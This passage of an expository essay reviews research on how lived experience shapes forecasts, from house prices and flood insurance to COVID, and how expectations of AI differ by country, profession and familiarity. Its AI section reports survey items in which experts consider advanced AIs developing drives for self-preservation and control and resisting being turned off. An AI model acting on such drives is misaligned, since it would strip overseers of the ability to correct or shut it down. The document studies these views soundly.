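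The researchers also asked about the year beginning two years after the survey. Local prices have almost no bearing on national prices that far ahead. Yet local prices influenced these forecasts nearly as much as the one-year forecasts when measured by ZIP code, and about two-thirds as much when measured by state.

However, a woman can know how closely her town follows the country only if she has the national figures that she is supposed to lack. She may just assume that her town is typical. Kuchler and Zafar call this naive extrapolation, and they found more of it among people without a degree or with weak numeracy. Wishful thinking is an unlikely cause, because homeowners and renters extrapolated equally, even though rising house prices are good news for owners and bad news for renters.

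Losing a job had a similar effect. Because the survey followed the same people for up to a year, the researchers could compare a person's answers in and out of work. People put the chance of a rise in national unemployment 1.44 percentage points higher when they were unemployed than when they had a job. The average answer was about 37%.

These shifts are small. People's reliance on prices in their own ZIP codes widened the spread of their national forecasts by about 9%. Local prices, personal characteristics and the month of the survey together accounted for only about 4% of the differences between respondents. Experience moved expectations further than it should have, but most of the disagreement about house prices had other sources.

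### Officials who had a better forecast

Households may not know the figures, but the governors of the Federal Reserve, who help to set American interest rates, can read forecasts by expert analysts. According to Malmendier and Hamilton, the governors' inflation forecasts still lean away from the experts' figures and towards the inflation they have lived through, which makes the forecasts less accurate. The most vivid case the two describe is Henry Wallich, who grew up in Germany during the hyperinflation of the 1920s and dissented 27 times as a governor because he was worried about inflation.

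Wallich's dissents prove little by themselves, because American inflation was often high while he served and some of the dissents may have been right. The loss of accuracy is much stronger evidence, because it is measured against an outside standard, which most research on experience lacks.

In *Experience Effects in Finance* (2021), Malmendier argues from such cases that learned facts cannot undo the effect of experience. She links this to how the brain strengthens connections it uses often, though she warns that tying molecular evidence to human choices is "necessarily daring". She grants that the availability heuristic leads to similar conclusions, so the case for an experience effect does not depend on the biology.

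Experience can mislead even when people remember it accurately. Surveys had long found that women expect higher inflation than men. Malmendier and Hamilton report that the difference exists only in households where the woman does most of the grocery shopping. Food prices are easy to notice, and they often rise faster or swing more than other prices. A shopper who accurately remembers the prices she has seen can therefore still misjudge inflation, much like Fiedler's participants who drew too many cards from one part of the file.

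### Insurance after a flood

People see new house prices every month, but most years on a flood plain pass without a flood. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied what people do when one comes. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, and nearly all buyers do so by choice. Official maps show which properties are at risk, and the premium does not change after a flood. Gallagher combined insurance records with a list of large floods that presidents had declared disasters.

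In communities that a flood had hit, the number of policies per person was 9% higher the year after the flood than the year before it. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the earlier level. (A rise of 9% means 109 policies where there used to be 100, so most uninsured households stayed uninsured.)

A flood should raise people's estimates somewhat, and Gallagher used a standard formula to work out how much. Suppose that a homeowner's initial beliefs are worth α floods in α + β years, and that she then learns of S floods in t years. Her estimate of the yearly chance should be

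(S + α) / (t + α + β)

For illustration, if α = 1, β = 9 and the record shows five floods in fifty years, her estimate is 6/60, or 10%. One more flood the next year raises it to 7/61, or 11.5%. A newcomer who starts with the same beliefs but counts only her own five dry years goes from 1/15 (6.7%) to 2/16 (12.5%) after the same flood. The newcomer's estimate nearly doubles because her record is much shorter.

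Gallagher simulated homeowners who knew fifty years of local floods and weighed them all equally. Their estimates of flood risk generally rose too little after a flood and then declined too slowly to match the insurance records. A model in which older floods counted for less did better. But many versions of a third model also matched the records without assuming that people forget past floods. In that model, people counted only the floods since they had moved to the county, and newcomers arrived at the average American rate of 5.5% a year.

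The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, as would be expected if new residents do not know about old floods. But counties with more people moving in did not have a larger jump. Gallagher concludes that forgetting, ignorance of the past and the availability heuristic could each explain the pattern. Some of the rise may not reflect beliefs, since people who accept federal disaster aid can be required to keep insurance afterwards.

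His findings about television are harder to square with careful learning. Communities that stayed dry but had the same local television stations as a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much. It made no difference how near they were to the flood, or whether the flooded county had a flood history like their own. People seem to have responded to the coverage without asking how much the flood revealed about their own risk. (Or perhaps the news reminded them of a purchase they had been putting off.)

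People can react too strongly to a single flood and still end up with more accurate expectations. Most specialists think too few Americans have flood insurance. If they are right, neglecting insurance in quiet years is a worse mistake than overreacting to a flood. Gallagher largely agrees, but cautions that most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more for insurance than their expected damage, and that some in the dry communities may have bought too much.

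In another American case, part of the response lasted. Petkov and Ortega (2025) found in *Learning from experience* that insurance rose sharply after a large storm, both in the official flood zone and just outside it. The increase vanished after three years inside the zone but was highly persistent outside it, where they found that homes also faced substantial risk. A plausible explanation is that the maps had already warned people inside the zone, so they learned little from the storm, while people outside learned about a real risk they hadn't recognised. If so, homeowners are better at distinguishing new information from reminders than the television results suggest.

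### Learning from odds and learning from cases

Some neglect of rare dangers follows from simple counting. If a danger has a 1% chance of striking in any year, independently of other years, the chance that a person sees nothing in thirty years is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

Suppose that a danger has a 1% chance of striking each person each year, independently of whether it strikes others, and that everyone estimates this chance from how often it has struck them in the past 30 years. About 74% of people would estimate 0%, and the other 26% would estimate at least 3.3%. The average estimate would be correct, at about 1%, but most people would underestimate the danger and the rest would overestimate it, even if nobody had forgotten or exaggerated anything.

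A more careful person would not conclude from thirty quiet years that the yearly chance is 0%. Even if it were as high as 9.5%, one person in twenty would still have thirty quiet years in a row.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in the laboratory. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave two groups the same gambles. One group read the amounts and the odds. The other group saw two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to find out what each one paid, and then made a single choice that counted.

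In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the people who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled. The samplers typically pressed the buttons about fifteen times in all. A sampler who pressed the risky button seven of those times had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

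Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018) combined the evidence in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The largest cause was that people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome, but a gap remained even when their samples matched the true odds. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of gamble.

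These experiments are compatible with the economic studies, even though investors and householders gave too much weight to what they had lived through and people in the laboratory acted as if rare events mattered too little. A person has usually not lived through a rare event, so the few who have may overrate it while everyone else neglects it. Gallagher's insurance records show roughly this pattern before and after a flood.

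### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, 2011) found that people who had read about past near-misses were less likely to choose flood insurance than people who had not. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Information about near-misses made them more willing to stay, even when the researchers varied the stated chance of damage.

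Some reassurance is reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks her house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% chance of damage in each hurricane, or weak, with a 40% chance. If it comes through three hurricanes undamaged, the probability that it is sturdy rises to

(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.6³) ≈ 80%

But if an engineer who has inspected the house tells her that the next storm has a 30% chance of wrecking it, he has already accounted for how the house is built, and her earlier escapes should hardly change that estimate. The evacuation study is closer to this second case, so the effect there looks like a mistake.

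Near-misses sometimes make people careless, but in later work Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more precautions when a near-miss showed them how close they had come to harm. When a house escapes damage, that can be evidence that the house is strong or that the street is dangerous, and people's response depends partly on which they notice.

### When unusual weather stops seeming unusual

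Slow changes pose a different problem, because each year may look much like the last few. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examined 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

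People posted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But where a county's cold weeks had been unusually cold for more than five years running, another such week no longer attracted extra posts. Unusual heat lost its novelty even faster, though those estimates were less precise. The cold-weather results suggested that people based their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, mostly two to four.

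People had apparently stopped remarking on the weather even though it still bothered them. To test whether they had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the mood of these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

Moore and colleagues applied this moving idea of normal to projections of the American climate under high greenhouse gas emissions. Projected temperatures rose a great deal by 2100, but in any one year they were only slightly above what people would by then consider normal, and in about a quarter of years they would seem cooler than normal.

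It is less clear that anyone here is making a mistake. To guess the temperature in the last week of March, a person in a warming county should rely on the past few years rather than the 1980s. Relying on recent years would mislead her if she were judging whether the climate had changed, but the study did not measure that. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* makes this point, and adds that other sources, including politics, also shape people's views on climate change. In earlier research, political orientation and beliefs about global warming had more influence than actual temperatures on whether people blamed a warm winter on climate change.

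### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

Experience sometimes helps people to act in time. Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou (2021), in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared how countries reacted in early 2020. In countries that had suffered from SARS, a related and deadlier coronavirus, in 2003, internet searches showed that people paid attention to the new disease sooner, and governments also responded sooner. SARS had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide, but people in Hong Kong and Taiwan still remembered the closed schools and masks, while most Europeans knew of it only from foreign news seventeen years before.

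Given what happened next, the faster response was the better one, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of that speed came from memories of SARS. Most of the places that SARS hit hardest are close to mainland China and receive many travellers from there, so people in them had more reason to worry in January 2020 regardless of what they remembered. Several of these places had also changed their laws, hospitals and disease-control agencies after 2003. With those changes in place, even a health official who had never heard of SARS would have acted quickly. Mask-wearing was also already common in much of East Asia.

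Canada offers a partial check, because it is far from China but had more than 40 deaths from SARS. Its death rate from COVID-19 in 2020 was far higher than Taiwan's, so a national history of SARS was not enough to keep deaths that low. One country can't settle the question, especially since Canada's SARS deaths were concentrated around Toronto and many Canadians may have remembered little of the outbreak.

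One success also doesn't show that preparing for a repeat of the past is a good habit. The memory of SARS helped because the new disease was similar enough for the same measures to work. People who prepare for what they remember can also prepare for the wrong thing, or for something that never comes. Kates's flood-plain residents expected no flood much larger than the last, and American officials in 1976 campaigned against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived.

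### Error or short memory

The best evidence of error comes from people who had a better answer available. The Federal Reserve's governors could read the experts' forecasts, but their own were less accurate. The participants who relied on near-misses when deciding whether to evacuate had been told the chance of damage. Kuchler and Zafar's respondents were less well informed, but their reliance on local prices still looks like an error, because it was no stronger where those prices were a better guide. Gallagher's television viewers probably made an error too, if they were changing their beliefs and not just acting on a reminder.

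Sensible learning with a limited memory explains much of the description–experience gap, since people who have not seen a rare outcome have no observation of it to weigh. It also explains why people's idea of normal weather shifts over time. That shifting idea is a good basis for predicting next week's weather.

Either cause could explain the effect of lifetime stock returns and the rise and fall of flood insurance. An investor who ignores the years before her birth may not know what happened in them, or may know and be unmoved. Household savings surveys and insurance records that count policies by town cannot show which. The comparison of SARS countries has a different ambiguity, since it does not separate what people remembered from what their governments had built.

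The two explanations can also both be true. A short memory is rational only if looking further back would take more effort than it is worth. That is believable for somebody choosing a coat, but much less so for a homeowner whose town hall has to display the flood map.

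## How expectations of AI differ by country, profession and familiarity

Machines have never been able to do all human work, so people who forecast that change can't look up a past case, as a homeowner who has forgotten the last flood can. They have to extend a trend, reason about causes or trust other people. Their surroundings can affect which trends they notice, which causes they know about and whom they trust.

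People also tend to mix what they expect from AI with what they want from it. One person may be sure that AI will soon decide who gets a bank loan and hate the idea, while another may long for an AI doctor but not believe that one is coming. If a pollster asks them only whether they are "optimistic" about AI, their answers won't show what they expect.

### Researchers from different regions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, mainly about when *high-level machine intelligence* will be feasible. This means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, from 2016, which became known partly for its regional gap. Researchers who had studied in Asia estimated a 50% chance of such machines within about 30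 years, while those who had studied in North America estimated a 50% chance within 74 years.

The gap looked much smaller in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. (The later figure compares Asia with all other regions together, not just with North America, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.)

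The researchers grouped people by where they had studied rather than where they lived. Someone who took a degree in Beijing and then spent fifteen years in California counts as Asian. The gap may therefore reflect early surroundings or the kind of person who takes up AI in each region, but it is weak evidence about the effect of where people live now.

This gap is also smaller than the effect of wording. Half of the respondents named the year by which they gave such machines a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. People whose answers depend this much on wording probably have no firm date in mind, so the survey doesn't show two research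 cultures with settled, opposing forecasts.

Respondents' hopes and fears did not closely match the dates they predicted. The median respondent who had studied in Asia gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. But when asked separately how good or bad the overall outcome would be, those who had studied in Asia gave slightly more weight than others to an extremely good outcome and the same weight to an extremely bad one. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in a group's answers can move its median from 5% to 10%.

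Only 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted took part. In the journal version of the paper, they report that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the regional gap is due to who chose to answer. The predicted dates are probably already outdated. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

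### Germany, China and larger polls

Outside the research community, countries seem to differ more in what people want from AI than in what they expect of it. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about things AI might do or cause in the next ten years. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100 to +100.

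| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | +12 | +22 |
| Personal risk | +4 | +18 |
| Usefulness | +22 | +7 |
| Overall value (negative to positive) | +20 | −12 |

The Germans expected slightly more of these things to happen, but that difference could easily be due to chance in such small samples. The difference in overall value is much too large to put down to chance. On average, the two groups expected about as much from AI but disagreed about whether to welcome it.

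The averages hide some large disagreements about particular statements. The Germans thought it likely that AI would decide on loans (+58) and favour certain groups of people (+63), while the Chinese participants thought both unlikely (−24 and −23). These figures are weak evidence about national character, because each person rated only 15 statements and so only about a dozen people in each country rated any one of them. The Germans also gave "AI increases social justice" one of their highest risk scores, which looks more like noise than a real opinion. The researchers found participants through friends, colleagues and relatives, so even the averages may not hold for the two countries as a whole.

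Larger polls confirm that feelings about AI differ between countries. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021. Worry was most common in rich countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, while excitement was most common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. In 2025 the Pew Research Center polled people in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

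Factors other than national culture could also explain these differences. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education mainly explained people's attitudes, with young, educated men the most positive. Nigerians are on average far younger than Canadians, so some of the apparent cultural difference between them may be due to age. A South Korean who feels less concerned about AI than an American may still expect as much from it, or more.

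### Experts who know the safety arguments, and experts who don't

Expectations also differ within the AI profession. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why some specialists think AI could destroy humanity and others dismiss the idea. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Roughly two-thirds of the 111 participants were academics. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

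Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that the catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for control and self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives.

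Field's results don't show that experts belong to two camps. He linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, and he did not sort the respondents into groups. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Many experts apparently think that the danger deserves attention but is exaggerated.

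Views differed clearly by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people. Most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

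Field's most quoted finding is about how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of it, but this is a mistake. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

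Respondents who knew terms such as *scalable oversight*, which means keeping control of AIs as they become more capable than people, were more worried. Among those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The error view would predict this, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The ten or so safety researchers, who learn these terms for their job, may account for much of the correlation. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem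 with their survey, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means.

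### Four texts that changed few minds

If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why it is hard to give machines the right goals;
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of several new technologies;
- an extract from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI;
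- a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline.

Respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect, including Russell's essay, which readers liked best.

Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. The experiment may also have been too small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large difference between texts. The reading also took only five minutes, which is too short to expect a researcher to rethink the future of their field.

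Some written comments suggest that unfamiliarity was not the main obstacle. One respondent complained that the text extended a trend line without any reason to expect the trend to continue, and added that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market. Another compared the argument to older claims that machines would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. These respondents had met such arguments before and thought them bad. They may have been wrong, but more exposure to them would probably not have changed their minds.

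### Experts and the public

The familiarity explanation fits the general public less well, though they know less about AI than any of Field's respondents. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2025) put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public.

The experts thought the developments were more likely (+25 against +13 for the public), less risky (+19 against +35) and more useful (+15 against −5). They also gave risk less weight. In a statistical model of whether people saw AI as good or bad overall, usefulness counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Both groups gave negative ratings of overall value, averaging −4 for experts and −20 for the public.

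The public and the experts largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others, but they differed on some frightening ones. The public rated it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity, that people will lose control of it and that it will make them lonely. If people simply judged unfamiliar dangers improbable, the public, which knows less about AI, should have rated the destruction of humanity as less likely than the experts did.

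A defender of the error view could answer that the public knows this danger from films, as did the Budapest students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed. People can be familiar with an event from stories without having any idea how it would happen.

It therefore matters what someone is familiar with. In Field's survey, respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried, but the most worried were also slightly less familiar with the practical concepts of machine learning. In the German study, people who work with AI were less worried than people who do not. Each kind of knowledge seems to go with its own expectations, so "unfamiliar with AI" is too vague to explain much. (The German experts also differed from the public in other ways. Their median age was 36.5 against 51, and nearly four in five were men, so not every difference between the groups is due to expertise.)

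### Whether San Francisco sees the future or lives in a bubble

Several leading AI companies are based in or near San Francisco, and some people there believe that the city gives them a view of AI that others lack. Aschenbrenner opens *Situational Awareness* (2024) with "You can see the future first in San Francisco." He then says that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in that city and the AI laboratories, understand what is about to happen.

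Others think that these people mostly listen to each other. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard both opinions when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will take over the work of improving AI, and whether progress would then become explosive. A startup founder said that many researchers "live in this world where their main concern is super intelligence", while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. A doctoral student contrasted European scepticism with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

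In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Everyone interviewed from the companies said they regularly discussed the subject at work. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. This resembles the start of Schelling's circle, in which people find a possibility strange because they have not seriously considered it.

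But the interviews can't show that place matters, because they compare employers, not cities. A professor at Berkeley lives a short train ride from San Francisco, while some company researchers work in London. The sample is also small, and ten of the 25 participants came through the interviewers' contacts or other participants' recommendations. Grace and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that researchers in academia and industry gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%. But their industry group includes many firms that don't build the most advanced models, so it could hide a difference between the few that do and everyone else.

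The evidence about other countries is weaker still. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. This can be consistent with the earlier dates given by researchers who had studied in Asia, because someone can expect machines to do every job by 2040 without expecting them to improve themselves explosively. Neither the professor's Weibo followers nor researchers who studied across Asia are a representative sample of people in China.

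### Four explanations for the split

People in AI companies may have better information, because they use models before anyone else and see how much each one improves on the last. One interviewee, a former company researcher, said that insiders remember what the technology was like two and four years ago, and all the arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false".

This is a good reason to listen to insiders, but a limited one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, which gave its staff a head start that could justify a somewhat different forecast, but hardly a disagreement of decades. Anyone can also see which doubts about AI have been refuted, and people who enjoy having proved the sceptics wrong may forget that some enthusiasts were wrong too. Private information could matter more in future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about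 release, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

Self-selection could produce the same split without anybody learning anything. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, suppose 200 believe AGI is near, and 30% of the believers but only 5% of the others join AI companies. The companies then employ 60 believers and 40 others, while 140 of the 900 researchers elsewhere are believers. Believers therefore make up 60% of the researchers inside the companies and about 16% of those outside. Selection can also distort surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

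Social pressure affects what people say in both companies and universities. One company researcher said that managers encourage discussion of these scenarios, but that in academia "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. A professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot. If this is right, some academics keep quiet about their worries and some company staff about their doubts, and newcomers in each place mistake the silence for agreement, much as in a cascade.

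The remaining explanation is money. Company researchers often own shares whose value depends on the belief that AI will soon transform the economy, and sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm focused on AI. Academics also have interests, including grants and reputations built on methods that the large companies may make obsolete.

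Financial interest explains company researchers' early dates for powerful AI better than it explains their fear of it. A shareholder would presumably like the public to believe that powerful AI is coming soon and will be safe. Yet 20 of the 25 interviewees, including company staff, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. One could reply that warning about a dangerously powerful product also advertises its power, but if both reassurance and alarm count as signs of self-interest, nothing a company researcher says could count against the financial explanation.

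### What would tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that people inside the companies will expect more from AI than people outside. They differ in what should happen to one person over time:

| Explanation | Before joining a company | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Expectations like those of other academics | Move towards colleagues' views | Change little at first |
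| Self-selection | Already like those of future colleagues | Change little | Change little |
| Social pressure | Like those of other academics | Move, but more in public than in private | Move towards views in the new workplace |
| Financial interest | Like those of other academics | Move, most for those with most shares | Move back once the shares are sold |

Four interviewees had left a leading company, and their views on the path to automated research were mixed. This is too few people to support any row of the table, and some may have left because of their views.

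Researchers can follow the same people over several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 AI researchers that went back to people who had answered in 2016, and describes it as the first known follow-up of this kind for AI forecasts. To test the four explanations, such a survey would also have to record each person's employer, city and financial stake in every round. It would need to be much larger, too, because if 5% of 296 people joined a leading company between two rounds, there would be only about 15 people to study.

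People may move because their expectations of AI have already begun to change, so even a large survey would have trouble showing whether moving changed them. For years, though, the United States allotted many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, so researchers could compare AI specialists who won a place with those who applied and lost. The two groups should have had similar expectations beforehand, so a later difference would suggest that moving had caused it.

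The lottery would not show why, because someone who moves to San Francisco gets new information, new friends and often shares in the company at the same time. To isolate the effect of information, a company could let outside researchers use an unreleased model, but not give them jobs or shares, and ask for their forecasts before and after. Companies already invite outsiders to test some models before release, so they would need to add little more than a questionnaire.

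## Whose expectations of AI have been more accurate

People at AI companies expect more from AI than academics do, but explaining why doesn't show which group is right. Finding out requires dated forecasts that can later be compared with what happened. Since 2022, researchers have collected such forecasts from specialists, superforecasters and the public, and a few insiders have published predictions precise enough to check.

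### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to find out what each group expected and whether either could persuade the other.

The 169 participants began by forecasting alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and people debated again before submitting their individual forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

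The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction. For questions about years after 2030, they therefore asked people to give their own view and to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who best predicted the others' answers. They call this method reciprocal scoring.

The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
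|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The figures for any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from a later article that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The expert figures for AI include only the answers of about 30 AI specialists. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones.

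### Why neither side moved

The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but they did not change their views. According to the evidence view, people who trust each other and share what they know should move closer together.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for support for what they already believed rather than weighing evidence methodically, and done so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which could happen to anyone who spends a lot of time with people who share their worry.

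Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and inferred that many of the more alarming arguments must have lost their defenders partway through.

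A smaller follow-up project dealt with much of this complaint. It brought together 22 people from the two extremes. One group put the danger from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and the organisers thought that each side largely understood the other's arguments by the end, but the two groups hardly changed their estimates. They were much closer on the chance of a wider range of AI disasters over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

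People in the tournament who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that more facts about AI would not have been enough. Something more general seems to influence their answers, perhaps their sense of how fragile the world is or the people they spend time with. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months discussing extinction are presumably also more worried about it than those who decline.

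The superforecasters had biases of their own. They were better than the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, and within both groups the better predictors gave lower estimates of the danger. These results are a weaker reason to trust the lower estimates than they might seem. As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

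All of these small percentages are also sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who were shown the odds of rare events such as death by lightning and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A member of the institute's staff thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts had mostly considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it on them, so the difference between 0.38% and 3% deserves more attention than either figure.

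### What had happened by the middle of 2025

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
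| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the superforecasters had thought it very unlikely.

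One surprise of this kind proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised. Four in a row look worse. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by

(21.4 × 25 × 43.5 × 8.6) / (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65

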